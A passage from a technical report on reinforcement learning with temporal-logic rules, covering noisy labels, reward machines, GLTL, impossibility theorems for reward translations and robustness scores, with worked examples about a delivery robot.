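For a 200-step run this is about 87%, and for a 1,000-step run it is more than 99.99%. A much better detector still causes trouble on long runs:

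| False alarms per step | Clean 200-step runs reported as violations | Clean 1,000-step runs reported as violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 10% |

Adalat and Belardinelli designed their monitors to give a fixed penalty for the rest of the run once the agent breaks a safety rule, so that a car that runs a red light cannot make up for it later. This is reasonable if the car really ran the light, but a false alarm also triggers the penalty for the rest of the run.

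The harm from these errors depends on how the monitor assigns costs. If breaking the rule costs 1 once per run, a robot that never collides has an average measured cost of 0.87 on 200-step runs. With a budget of 0.1, the multiplier keeps rising however carefully the robot drives, and the robot can get under the budget only by ending its runs within about ten steps. If the monitor instead adds 1 for every step spent in "broken", the average collision-free run costs about 114.

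A monitor that adds 1 for each reported collision and then keeps running is much less fragile. False alarms add an average of 2 to each 200-step run, and a designer who knows the error rate can compensate by raising the budget by 2, although that correction is specific to one detector in one building.

The alarm clause can fail in the opposite direction. If the labelling function falsely reports "dock" on 1% of steps, there is a 50% chance that the monitor will cancel an outstanding visit within 69 steps, even if the robot has not gone near the dock.

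The reliability of a detection also depends on how common the event is. Parac and colleagues work through an example on an office grid of 108 cells, two of which contain coffee machines. The coffee sensor detects a machine 99% of the time when there is one and stays silent 99% of the time when there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a detection is correct is

$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65.$$

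If the same sensor were used to detect an event that occurs on one step in a thousand, as collisions might, only about 9% of its detections would be correct. So a sensor's detections can be mostly correct in one building and mostly false in another, even if its error rates stay the same.

### Errors that repeat

The 87% figure assumes that errors are independent, but a detector that mistakes a glass door for an obstacle will probably do so every time the robot passes. Clustered errors affect fewer runs than independent errors with the same average rate. If the detector were faulty throughout 1% of runs and perfect in the rest, only 1% of clean runs would count as violations.

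Clustering causes a different problem for software that tries to allow for errors. One natural approach is to replace the single monitor state with a probability for each state, and to update those probabilities after every uncertain label. Li, Chen and colleagues show how this goes wrong with a mining robot that can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. At one cell, the robot's model gives a 30% chance that there is gold. If the software treats each dig there as independent evidence, the estimated probability that the robot has found gold after $k$ digs is

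$$1 - 0.7^{\,k}.$$

That is 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. The true probability stays at 30%, because either every dig at that cell yields gold or none does. The robot learned to dig repeatedly at the same cell.

Li, Chen and colleagues compared three ways to track a reward machine's state. The first treats each label as correct. The second updates probabilities as if errors were independent. The third, temporal dependency modelling, trains a neural network to estimate the machine's state directly from the whole history, so it can learn which errors are correlated.

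They tested all three methods on the mining problem, two grid worlds with image observations and a simulated robot car. The third method performed well in all four environments and came close to an agent with access to the true labels. The other two did well in some environments and badly in others. One of the grid worlds has a traffic light that the agent cannot see while reversing, and an agent that assumed its labels were correct often reversed through the red light.

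The best method also needs the most information about the environment. Except in the mining problem, Li, Chen and colleagues trained their networks on 2,000 episodes per environment (103,000 to 3.7 million steps), labeled with the correct propositions and reward-machine states. In the two grid worlds, they kept training the networks on new data while the agent learned. Because each network estimates the state of one specific reward machine, a new rule requires a new network even in the same environment.

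Training also used correct rewards, which the finished policy does not need. Label errors could therefore mislead the agent about its progress on the task, but they did not change what it was rewarded for. In PPO-LTL, the labels determine both the monitor's state and the cost, so the same errors would also distort the objective.

A general-purpose model might replace some of the environment-specific data. Li, Chen and colleagues gave pictures of the traffic-light world and written descriptions of the propositions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images. GPT-4o had no training on that environment, but its labels were nearly as useful for tracking the reward machine as those of the custom network. The researchers tested this on 100 recorded runs in one simple world and did not train an agent with the labels.

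### Learning the rule from unreliable labels

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) covers the harder case where the agent isn't given a reward machine. Its method, Prob-IRM, uses Bayes' rule to convert the sensor readings into probabilities and samples several possible traces from each run. It then searches for a small reward machine that agrees with most of those traces. The agent trains with that machine, and Prob-IRM learns a new one when the old one no longer fits how runs end.

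The 2024 version used a table-based learner on grid worlds. Parac and colleagues' 2026 version uses PPO instead and adds a world of moving coloured balls with continuous positions. In the main office experiments, they made the sensor for the first required event unreliable. When the agent could fetch coffee and mail in either order, they made both of those sensors unreliable. They set the probability that a detection was correct to 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8.

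These levels are less severe than they look. With two coffee machines in 108 cells, a sensor must be right on about 99.5% of steps for 80% of its detections to be correct.

Prob-IRM solved all three office tasks at 1.0 and 0.9, performing about as well as a correct handwritten reward machine, though it took longer to train. At 0.8 it did worse on the hardest task, visiting four places in order, because of one difficult set of maps. An earlier method that ignores sensor errors did well in the office with perfect sensors, but failed to converge on the four-place task with noisy ones.

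In a separate test at the 0.8 level, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful run without any label errors falls exponentially with task length.

Small errors also accumulated during execution, as in the false-alarm calculation. When Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors unreliable in the coffee task, the agent with the learned machine outperformed the one with the correct handwritten machine. The handwritten machine's probability that the task was finished rose a little at every step, which could end the run too early. The learned machine's probability rose more slowly. A reward machine that is correct for perfect labels is therefore not always the best one to use with a poor sensor.

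Prob-IRM still depends on its environment. It needs each sensor's error rates and an estimate of how often each event occurs, which Parac and colleagues measured in the environment. It also needs a reliable signal of when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, for example from a human supervisor. For the delivery robot, someone would have to know for certain whether it hit anything, which the collision detector was supposed to determine.

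### Learning the labels themselves

One can train a new labelling function instead of correcting a poor one. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* trains a neural network to label states, using recorded runs in which every state is correctly labelled. A person then writes a reward machine using the same propositions. As the agent practises the task, it computes its own rewards from the network's labels, without any further outside signal.

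The experiments used two environments. GeoGrid is a grid of coloured shapes that the agent sees as images, and its training data were 5,000 runs of random movement. DrawerWorld is a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. People operated the arm by hand to produce 350 runs, each involving at most one box.

The agents then learned tasks that rarely or never appeared in the data. In DrawerWorld, they learned to pick up all three boxes in order, averaging a score of 1.00 out of 1 over five training runs. They averaged 0.61 on a task that required finding and lifting a green box. In GeoGrid, the same learned labels worked for four reward machines, including one that required visiting red, blue and green objects in order while avoiding triangles.

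Agents scored zero on every DrawerWorld task when trained with a network that had learned to predict each task's rewards directly from the same recordings. The network's predicted rewards for these agents were high, but their rewards under the true labels were low. Learning one proposition at a time worked better, probably because the recordings contained many examples of a lifted box but none of the complete three-box task.

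With labels alone and no extra rewards for progress, the agents in DrawerWorld scored zero on all three tasks, because random movement almost never lifts a box. To estimate progress, the method learns two more functions for each proposition, one for making it true and one for making it false. It learns them from the same recordings, and they are just as specific to the environment.

The researchers still relied on a handwritten labelling function to label the recordings, although they suggest that people could do this by hand in other settings. They also acknowledge that ambiguous propositions remain a concern. If near misses are labelled as collisions in the recordings, the network will learn to label them that way too.

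The method learns a labelling function that can be reused for many formulas in one environment, but it does not make it easier to move a formula to a new environment. GeoGrid and DrawerWorld each had their own propositions, recordings and trained network. A hospital could use one set of learned labels for delivery, cleaning and night-time rules, but it would first have to collect and label runs there.

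## Why the same cost can reward different behaviour in different environments

A hospital can copy the warehouse's formula, weights and discount factor, give its robot perfectly reliable labels, and still get a robot that behaves differently. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) trace this to a general weakness of reward functions. They compare reinforcement learning to running a program, with the environment as the input, the reward function as the program and the policy as the output. Ideally, the same reward function would work in every environment. Rewards come close to this when every outcome has a value in one unit, such as time, money or energy, but it is hard to assign such a value to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. People who make up these values often have to change them and retrain when the environment changes.

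### A cost that works at one level of risk and fails at another

Littman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that makes a single choice. Action $a_1$ takes the agent through a bad state for one step, such as scraping a wall, and then to the goal. With probability $1-p$, action $a_2$ takes the agent to the goal while avoiding bad states, but with probability $p$ the agent gets stuck in a bad state forever. Both routes to the goal take two steps. The task is to maximise the chance of reaching the goal without ever entering a bad state. Action $a_1$ never achieves this and $a_2$ achieves it with probability $1-p$, so $a_2$ is the right choice for every $p$ below 1.

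Now let the discount factor be 0.8, the goal be worth 1 and every step in a bad state cost $r$. The two actions have the values

$$V(a_1) = 0.64 - 0.8r, \qquad V(a_2) = 0.64(1-p) - pr(0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots) = 0.64(1-p) - 4pr.$$

The careful action is worth more when

$$0.8\,r\,(1 - 5p) > 0.64\,p.$$

The cost $r$ must satisfy $r(1-5p) > 0.8p$. If $p$ is below 0.2, $r$ has to exceed $0.8p/(1-5p)$, which is 0.16 at $p = 0.1$ and 3.04 at $p = 0.19$. If $p$ is 0.2 or higher, no positive cost works, because the left side is zero or negative for every positive $r$. At $p = 0.3$, $r$ would have to be below −0.48, which would mean rewarding the agent for hitting things.

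Raising the cost fails because it makes both actions worse. With a discount factor of 0.8, being stuck forever costs as much as $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ single steps. Once $p$ exceeds one fifth, the careful action has the higher expected cost, and a larger $r$ widens the gap. For a general discount factor $\gamma$, the careful action has the lower expected cost only when $p < 1-\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a 1% chance of getting stuck is already too high.

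Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the owner wants. An owner who pays for repairs by the metre might reasonably prefer one certain scrape to a 30% chance of endless scraping, and the per-step cost leads the agent to that choice. If the cost is a real price, the agent should behave differently when the risks change. Littman and colleagues' objection applies when the owner wants the formula satisfied and uses the cost only to achieve that.

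### Charging once, or rejecting the run

Two other encodings do better in this environment. With a monitor that remembers whether the agent has already entered a bad state, a programmer can charge $r$ for the first violation only. The values become $0.64 - 0.8r$ for $a_1$ and $0.64(1-p) - 0.8pr$ for $a_2$, so the careful action wins when

$$r > \frac{0.8\,p}{1-p}.$$

For each $p$ below 1, some cost now works, but no single cost works for all of them, because the right-hand side grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. On an endless run, a monitor that stays in "broken" and adds $r$ at every later step has the same effect as a single cost of $r/(1-\gamma)$, so no single $r$ works for every $p$ either.

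The other encoding treats the first violation as permanent rejection, after which the agent can't earn the goal reward. Then $a_1$ is worth 0 and $a_2$ is worth $0.64(1-p)$, which is positive for every $p$ below 1. The designer therefore doesn't need a cost.

| Chance of getting stuck | Cost at every bad step | Cost at first violation only | Permanent rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.16 | above 0.09 | no cost needed |
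| 0.19 | above 3.04 | above 0.19 | no cost needed |
| 0.3 | no positive cost works | above 0.34 | no cost needed |
| 0.9 | no positive cost works | above 7.2 | no cost needed |

Littman and colleagues credit their method's success to the extra memory, which allows a penalty on the first encounter and none afterwards. Based on the arithmetic, memory appears to be necessary but not sufficient, because a robot that is penalized once and then collects the full goal reward can still earn more by violating the rule than by obeying it. Their construction avoids this by rejecting the run.

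Rejection has a drawback of its own. After the first scrape, everything the robot can do is worth 0. It has no reason to free itself from the wall, avoid hitting a patient or finish the delivery. A designer might add a small cost $c$ for every bad step, including those after rejection, to limit the damage. With that cost, at any $p$ above 0.2, the careful action wins only if

$$c < \frac{0.8(1-p)}{5p-1}.$$

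The cost must be below 1.12 at $p = 0.3$ and below 0.023 at $p = 0.9$. So if the designer also cares about what happens after a violation, the right cost again depends on the environment.

### A longer detour

The example keeps both routes the same length, so discounting reduces both goal rewards equally. In a building, the careful route is often longer. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for arriving without a collision and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A short route has a 10% chance of a collision, while a detour has none but takes $n$ more steps. The detour is worth more only if

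$$0.99^{\,n} > 0.9.$$

This holds for 10 extra steps, where the left side is 0.904, but not for 11, where it is 0.895. If the detour takes 5 extra steps in the warehouse and 15 in the hospital, the robot will learn to take the detour in the warehouse and to risk the collision in the hospital. In both buildings, the detour satisfies the formula every time and the short route satisfies it only 90% of the time.

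A discount factor closer to 1 makes the robot accept longer detours, up to 105 extra steps at 0.999. But a per-step cost requires $p < 1-\gamma$, so raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 also lowers the limit on the risk that such a cost can handle from 1% to 0.1%.

Adding a penalty for the collision also helps, but no fixed penalty works in every building. If the chance of collision is 10% and the collision happens at about the time the robot would have arrived, a penalty of 9 makes the short route worth nothing, since $0.9 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0$. Any detour that is certain to reach the goal is then better, however long. With a 1% chance of collision, the penalty has to be 99. In general, it has to be $(1-q)/q$ for a collision probability of $q$.

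### Faster control and looser budgets

The total cost of a behaviour also depends on how long each step lasts. If a robot makes ten decisions per second and each bad step costs 1, leaning on a door for one second costs 10. At twenty decisions per second, the same contact costs 20. The faster rate also increases discounting over time. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, a reward ten seconds away keeps 37% of its value at the slower rate and 13% at the faster one. To preserve the original trade-off, a programmer has to halve the per-step cost and replace the discount factor with its square root, about 0.995. A 20-step deadline also shrinks from two seconds to one, so the programmer has to change it to 40 steps in the formula itself.

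A cost budget can weaken the rule without anyone changing the formula. Take a cost of 1 for every step that violates the rule, and a budget of 0.1 for the discounted average

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t c_t.$$

The agent may now violate the rule on 10% of its steps, weighted by the discount, even if the formula requires the rule to hold always. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it can violate the rule for the first ten steps, which carry 9.6% of the total weight. It can also obey the rule for 230 steps and violate it at every later step, which uses 9.9%. Both policies are within budget but have zero probability of satisfying the formula. Doubling the cost per step while keeping the same budget would halve the permitted share.

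If the budget instead limits the probability of ever breaking the rule, its effect still depends on the risks. Suppose the limit is 0.1 in Littman and colleagues' example, with no discounting. At $p = 0.05$, the careful action breaks the rule less often than the budget allows. Since $a_1$ always reaches the goal, the best policy within the budget uses up the rest by deliberately scraping the wall on about one run in twenty. At $p = 0.3$, no policy meets the budget. A budget of 0 would express "always" correctly, but no policy can meet it if even the careful action sometimes breaks the rule.

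### Why no amount of data settles "always"

One response is to drop the costs and have the agent directly maximise the probability of satisfying the rule. Littman and colleagues' second example shows why this is hard to learn. An agent starts in a good state and must stay there forever, a rule written as $G\,\text{good}$. At each step, action $a_1$ keeps it there with probability $p_1$ and action $a_2$ with probability $p_2$.

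If $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0.9999$, always taking $a_1$ satisfies the rule with certainty, while always taking $a_2$ satisfies it with probability 0, because the agent will eventually slip. If both probabilities are below 1, both policies satisfy the rule with probability 0. To choose well, the agent has to know whether a probability is exactly 1 or only very close to it. If it tries $a_2$ a thousand times, it has a 90% chance of seeing no slip, and for any larger number of trials, some smaller slip probability would be just as likely to go unseen.

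Small modelling errors matter much less with discounted rewards. If the agent earns 1 for every step in the good state and $\gamma = 0.99$, always taking $a_1$ is worth 100 and always taking $a_2$ is worth about 99, so confusing them loses only about 1% of the reward. More generally, a standard result called the *simulation lemma* shows that, for discounted rewards, a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model of the environment is close to optimal in the real one. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) restates an earlier result that safety rules lack this property. In the paper's example, every optimal policy for a model with arbitrarily small errors has probability 0 of satisfying the rule in the true environment, where another policy has probability 1.

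### Operators that expire

Littman and colleagues' remedy is *geometric linear temporal logic* (GLTL), in which each temporal operator has a fixed chance $\mu$ of expiring at every step, so it lasts about $1/\mu$ steps on average. Their paper also uses $\mu$ for the chance of continuing, but in this report it always means the chance of expiring.

- $F_\mu\,p$ holds if $p$ becomes true before the operator expires.
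- $G_\mu\,q$ holds if $q$ stays true until the operator expires.
- $q\,U_\mu\,p$ holds if $p$ becomes true before the operator expires and $q$ stays true until then.

When the random deadline expires, "eventually" and "until" count as failed, and "always" counts as satisfied. The chance of expiry is the same at every step, so the monitor doesn't have to count steps. A random deadline therefore adds no monitor states, unlike a fixed one.

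In the second example, let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the agent leaves the good state at each step. At every step the operator expires with probability $\mu$, which is a success, and otherwise the agent has to survive another move. The satisfaction probability $V$ of $G_\mu\,\text{good}$ therefore obeys

$$V = \mu + (1-\mu)(1-\varepsilon)V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \varepsilon - \mu\varepsilon}.$$

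Littman and colleagues give a slightly simpler version without the product term. With $\mu = 0.1$, the result changes gradually with the risk of slipping:

| Chance of leaving the good state per step | Satisfaction probability of ordinary "always" | Satisfaction probability of "always" with $\mu = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 53% |

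A small error in the agent's estimate of $\varepsilon$ now causes only a small error in the satisfaction probability.

For the first example, the formula is $\neg\text{bad}\;U_\mu\;\text{goal}$. The software combines the environment with a small decision process built from the formula, rejects the run at the first bad state, and gives a reward of 1 for acceptance. The best action is $a_2$ for every $p$ below 1. (The paper names $a_1$ here, but its own construction rejects every run that takes $a_1$.)

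Littman and colleagues also worked out the best policies for one formula on two 25-cell grids, where a move fails to go as intended 2% of the time. The agent had to reach a red cell without touching blue, then reach a green one. On the second grid, blue cells formed a partial barrier between red and green. The agent walked around the blue cells to reach red, then straight through them to reach green, because the formula bans blue only until the agent reaches red. The same formula produced sensible behaviour on both grids without retuned rewards.

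The title's claim of environment-independence is still too strong, because expiry penalises long routes just as discounting does. An agent that needs $n$ more steps has probability $(1-\mu)^n$ of finishing before the operator expires. With $\mu = 0.01$ this is $0.99^n$, so the agent again prefers a route with a 10% chance of failure to a safe route that is 11 steps longer. Littman and colleagues acknowledge that their policies tend to favour satisfying formulas quickly. GLTL removes the need to tune a penalty to the risk of getting stuck, but someone still has to choose $\mu$ with distances and step lengths in mind.

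### No discounted reward works for every risk

A more elaborate reward might avoid these problems, and Alur and colleagues define the condition it would have to meet. A translation builds the reward from the formula and the environment's states, actions, starting state and labels, without using the transition probabilities. It is *optimality-preserving* if, whatever those probabilities are, every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. This is a modest kind of environment-independence, since only the transition probabilities vary and the rest of the environment stays fixed.

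Even so, Alur and colleagues prove that no such translation into discounted rewards exists for a formula as simple as $F\,\text{goal}$. Their proof uses an environment with four states. One action usually reaches the goal immediately but has a small chance of stranding the agent. The other leads to a waiting state, where the agent has a small probability of moving to the goal at each step, so it is certain to arrive eventually but may take a very long time.

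Suppose the quick action succeeds 90% of the time, and the slow one gives a 1% chance of arriving at each step. With a reward of 1 on arrival and $\gamma = 0.99$, the slow action is worth

$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.99} \approx 0.50$$

of an immediate arrival, and the quick action is worth 0.90. The learner chooses the quick action, although the slow one has the higher satisfaction probability. A discount factor of 0.999 would correct this, but if the chance of arriving fell to 0.1% per step, even 0.999 would be too low. Whatever discount factor the translation fixes in advance, some environment is slow enough to defeat it.

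The theorem applies to every reward machine, and even to rewards that depend on the agent's whole history, so a better monitor doesn't help. Alur and colleagues add that a small change to the proof gives the same result for safety rules.

### What long-run averages can express

The proof relies on delayed rewards being worth less. A *limit-average* objective removes that effect because it rates a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run. For $F\,\text{goal}$, the monitor gives a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterwards. A run that reaches the goal has a long-run average of 1, and any other run has an average of 0, so the expected average equals the probability of satisfying the rule. For $G\,\neg\text{collision}$, the monitor gives a reward of 1 per step until the first collision and 0 afterwards.

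Alur and colleagues show that this translation preserves optimality for all such reachability and safety rules. The machine reads only labels, so programmers can use the same machine in the warehouse and the hospital. This is the strongest positive result for carrying over a formula and its reward values together. Its practical drawback is that a robot that takes a million steps to reach the customer scores as well as one that takes ten.

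For $G F\,\text{dock}$, which requires the robot to return to the dock infinitely often, Alur and colleagues prove that no finite machine reading only labels can work in every environment. This is because average reward depends on how often the robot docks, while the formula requires only that it never stops returning. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with two policies. The first guarantees an accepting step every ten steps. The second has a 0.5 probability of making every step accepting and otherwise never has an accepting step. The first policy is better, but a reward of 1 per accepting step gives it an average of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the second.

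A machine could keep giving reward for a while after each docking. But it must eventually stop, or a robot that docked once and never returned would receive as much reward as one that followed the rule. Because the machine has finitely many states, some environment has dockings so far apart that the reward stops long before the next one.

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* takes a different approach, which Alur and colleagues restate in their framework. Each time the monitor accepts, the run ends in a special "success" state with a small probability $1-\lambda$, and the agent maximises its chance of reaching that state. The run reaches it with probability 1 if the monitor accepts infinitely often, but can still reach it, with probability $1-\lambda^k$, if the monitor accepts only $k$ times.

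Suppose one policy docks 100 times and then wears out the robot's battery for good, while another has a 50% chance of docking forever and otherwise never docks. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the first policy reaches success 63% of the time, so the learner prefers it even though it never satisfies the formula. With $\lambda = 0.999$, its chance falls to about 10%, and the learner correctly prefers the second policy. But if the battery lasted for 1,000 dockings, the learner would again prefer the first policy at $\lambda = 0.999$.

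As Alur and colleagues state the theorem, for every finite environment and LTL formula, there is a threshold above which all values of $\lambda$ give an optimal policy. The threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know, so in practice people choose a large default. A similar scheme with two discount factors has the same limitation.

### A translation that learns the map

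Alur and colleagues left open whether a translation to average reward could handle all of LTL if the machine could depend on the environment's states and actions as well as labels. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that it can, and that it can also handle ω-regular rules, a larger class that includes all of LTL.

The reward needs memory. Suppose a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that visits once and then idles forever has the same long-run average reward as a car that idles from the start, because one visit doesn't affect an infinite average. No such reward can distinguish the two, even if its designer knows every transition probability.

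The reward machine tracks three things: the state of the formula's automaton, the set of product transitions the agent has seen so far, and a flag. It uses these transitions to find the loops that would satisfy the formula if the agent stayed in them forever, and it fixes one action for each state in each loop. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it is in one of these loops and follows the fixed actions. If it deviates, the flag changes and the rewards stop until it discovers a new transition.

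For $G F\,\text{dock}$, this means the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step of a loop that includes the dock, even between dockings. A loop that docks once every thousand steps gives the same reward per step as one that docks every second step, which solves the frequency problem.

Le and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest average reward also has the highest satisfaction probability, whatever the transition probabilities are. A policy within $\epsilon$ of the best average reward is also within $\epsilon$ of the best satisfaction probability. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and an agent that can see the full state, so it doesn't cover a robot that works from camera images.

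The machine is also enormous, because it needs a separate state for every set of product transitions the agent might have seen. A warehouse with 100 positions, four actions and a five-state monitor has up to 200,000 possible product transitions. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing how likely they are, the machine is about as small as the formula's automaton.

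The translation procedure is the same for every environment, but the reward machine it produces is specific to one environment's states, actions and labels. The hospital would need a new reward machine even if it kept the same formula. The theorem is therefore consistent with Alur and colleagues' negative result, which concerns machines that read only labels.

### What a learner can guarantee in finite time

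A correct reward is useful only if an agent can learn from it. Le and colleagues prove that an agent can do so in the limit. Their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems, using a discount factor of $1 - 1/k$ and an error tolerance of $1/k$ in round $k$. With probability 1, there is a round after which every policy it produces is optimal, but nobody can tell from the data when that round has been reached.

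This limitation isn't specific to their algorithm. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when a learner can be *probably approximately correct* (PAC). For any tolerance $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, a PAC learner must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, produce a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on $\epsilon$, $\delta$, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities.

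They prove that such a learner exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning that for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ steps of every run determine whether the formula holds. "No collision in the first 200 steps" is finitary, but $G\,\neg\text{collision}$ and $F\,\text{deliver}$ are not. Neither is "always dock within 20 steps of an alarm", because new alarms can keep coming. Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for safety rules.

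The proof compares two environments that differ in a single respect. In both, the agent has two actions that usually leave it where it is. In one environment, $a_1$ occasionally leads to the goal and $a_2$ occasionally leads to a trap, each with probability $p$. In the other, the actions are swapped. Until the agent sees one of these rare moves, it can only guess which environment it is in. Yang and colleagues show that a learner needs at least

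$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For a 10% failure probability, that is 161 samples at $p = 0.01$ and about 1.6 million at $p = 10^{-6}$. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment. The result holds even if the learner can use a simulator to try any action in any state. When Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

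The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, so it doesn't prevent an agent from learning well in a particular one. Yang and colleagues describe how extra knowledge can restore a guarantee, which then depends on a fact about one environment. Brázdil and colleagues (2014) use the environment's smallest transition probability, and Fu and Topcu (2014) use the time it takes to settle into a steady state. Another option is to change the logic, as GLTL does, but Yang and colleagues leave the formal learnability of GLTL to future research.

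Using finite episodes is the simplest way to avoid this problem. If every run lasts exactly $H$ steps, the monitor can give a reward of 1 at the last step if the trace satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. Yang and colleagues use a similar reduction to prove the positive half of their theorem.

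$H$ then has to suit the building. An episode of 200 steps may be enough in the warehouse. But if the hospital's customer is 250 steps from the start, every policy breaks the delivery clause and earns 0, so a robot that nearly arrives gets the same reward as one that never leaves its dock.

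## Measuring how badly a rule is broken

A yes-or-no check gives every failed run the same reward. Early in training nearly every run fails, and if all 20 runs in a batch fail, PPO has no better-than-average action to make more likely. If an untrained robot satisfies the formula on one run in 10,000, the first success takes about 500 such batches on average.

*Quantitative semantics* replace the verdict with a number, called robustness, that measures by how much a run satisfies or breaks the formula.

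### From a margin to a score for the whole run

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used robustness as a reward for robots. Their language, truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), builds formulas from inequalities of the form $f(s) < c$, where $f$ computes a number such as speed from the state. The robustness of an inequality is its margin, $c - f(s)$. Larger formulas get their robustness from their parts. If $\rho(\varphi, i)$ is the robustness of $\varphi$ from step $i$ of a run that ends at step $H$, then:

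$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(f(s) < c,\; i) &= c - f(s_i) \\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\; i) &= -\rho(\varphi, i) \\
\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi,\; i) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi, i),\, \rho(\psi, i)\big) \\
\rho(\varphi \vee \psi,\; i) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi, i),\, \rho(\psi, i)\big) \\
\rho(G\varphi,\; i) &= \min_{i \le j \le H} \rho(\varphi, j) \\
\rho(F\varphi,\; i) &= \max_{i \le j \le H} \rho(\varphi, j) \\
\rho(\varphi\, U\, \psi,\; i) &= \max_{i \le j \le H} \min\Big(\rho(\psi, j),\, \min_{i \le k < j} \rho(\varphi, k)\Big)
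\end{aligned}
$$

The run satisfies the formula if the result is positive and breaks it if the result is negative. A result of exactly 0 does not determine which.

Take a robot that must at some point come within 0.2 m of the customer and must always stay more than 0.5 m from obstacles:

| Step | Distance to customer | Margin | Distance to nearest obstacle | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 m | −4.8 | 1.2 m | 0.7 |
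| 1 | 3.0 m | −2.8 | 0.7 m | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 m | −0.8 | 0.9 m | 0.4 |

"Eventually" takes the best margin in the first column, −0.8, and "always" takes the worst margin in the second, 0.2. "And" takes the smaller of these, so the run scores −0.8. A robot that stayed at its starting point would score −4.8, so the learner can now tell the two runs apart.

The alarm clause is less convenient because an alarm is either on or off and has no natural margin, so someone has to choose one. If "alarm" counts as +1 when it is on, the implication $\text{alarm} \rightarrow F\,\text{dock}$ has robustness $\max(-1, \rho(F\,\text{dock}))$ at that step. If the dock counts as reached within 0.5 m, a robot that gets no closer than 30 m and one that gets within 2 m both score −1. The score starts to rise only within 1.5 m of the dock. Setting the alarm's value to 100 would lower the floor to −100, which is too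 low to affect the score in any ordinary building.

Li and colleagues tested robustness as a reward on a simulated three-joint arm. In one task the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In another it had to visit three goals in order, without revisiting any, while avoiding three obstacles. They compared robustness with a reward that assigned fixed points to goals and collisions, and with a hand-tuned reward based on distances. On the simpler task, the distance-based reward did about as well as robustness. On the harder one, robustness did considerably better, and the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed-point reward. However, they measured success by robustness, which only one of the three rewards directly trained the arm to increase.

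They also trained a Baxter robot, a two-armed research machine, to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained on a hand-written reward failed to learn when to open the gripper.

In this method the learner gets its score only at the end of the run, because a minimum or maximum over the run can still change until then. Robustness measures how close the run came to satisfying the rule, but doesn't identify which step broke it.

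*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is the best-known language with this kind of score. Its formulas also use inequalities, but they describe quantities that vary over real time, and each temporal operator can have a time interval. For example, $F_{[0,20]}\,\text{dock}$ means "dock within 20 seconds". Because the deadline is in seconds, it stays the same length of time when the robot's control rate changes, unlike a deadline counted in steps. Li and colleagues designed TLTL without required deadlines because a badly chosen one can make a feasible task impossible for the hardware. Their example is a robot putting a beer in the fridge, where nobody has a firm view on how long opening the door should take.

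### Metres or centimetres

Consider two rules for a vehicle: keep more than 0.5 m from obstacles, and drive below 10 m/s. At a distance of 0.7 m and a speed of 9 m/s, it is keeping both. The score depends on the unit of distance:

| Unit of distance | Distance margin | Speed margin | Score | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | more distance |
| Centimetres | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | less speed |

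The verdict is the same in both rows, but the learner gains by steering away from the obstacle when the unit is metres and by braking when it is centimetres.

The choice of distance unit can also change which policy is best. Suppose one policy keeps 0.9 m away at 9.7 m/s and another keeps 0.6 m away at 7 m/s. With distance in metres, they score 0.3 and 0.1, so the first is better, but with distance in centimetres they score 0.3 and 3, so the second is better. The formula doesn't specify how much distance is worth a given difference in speed.

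Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is "susceptible to scaling" and that an agent may therefore optimize only one clause. In the toaster task, the gripper's position ran from 0 to 100 while the other margins were distances, so they rescaled it by hand.

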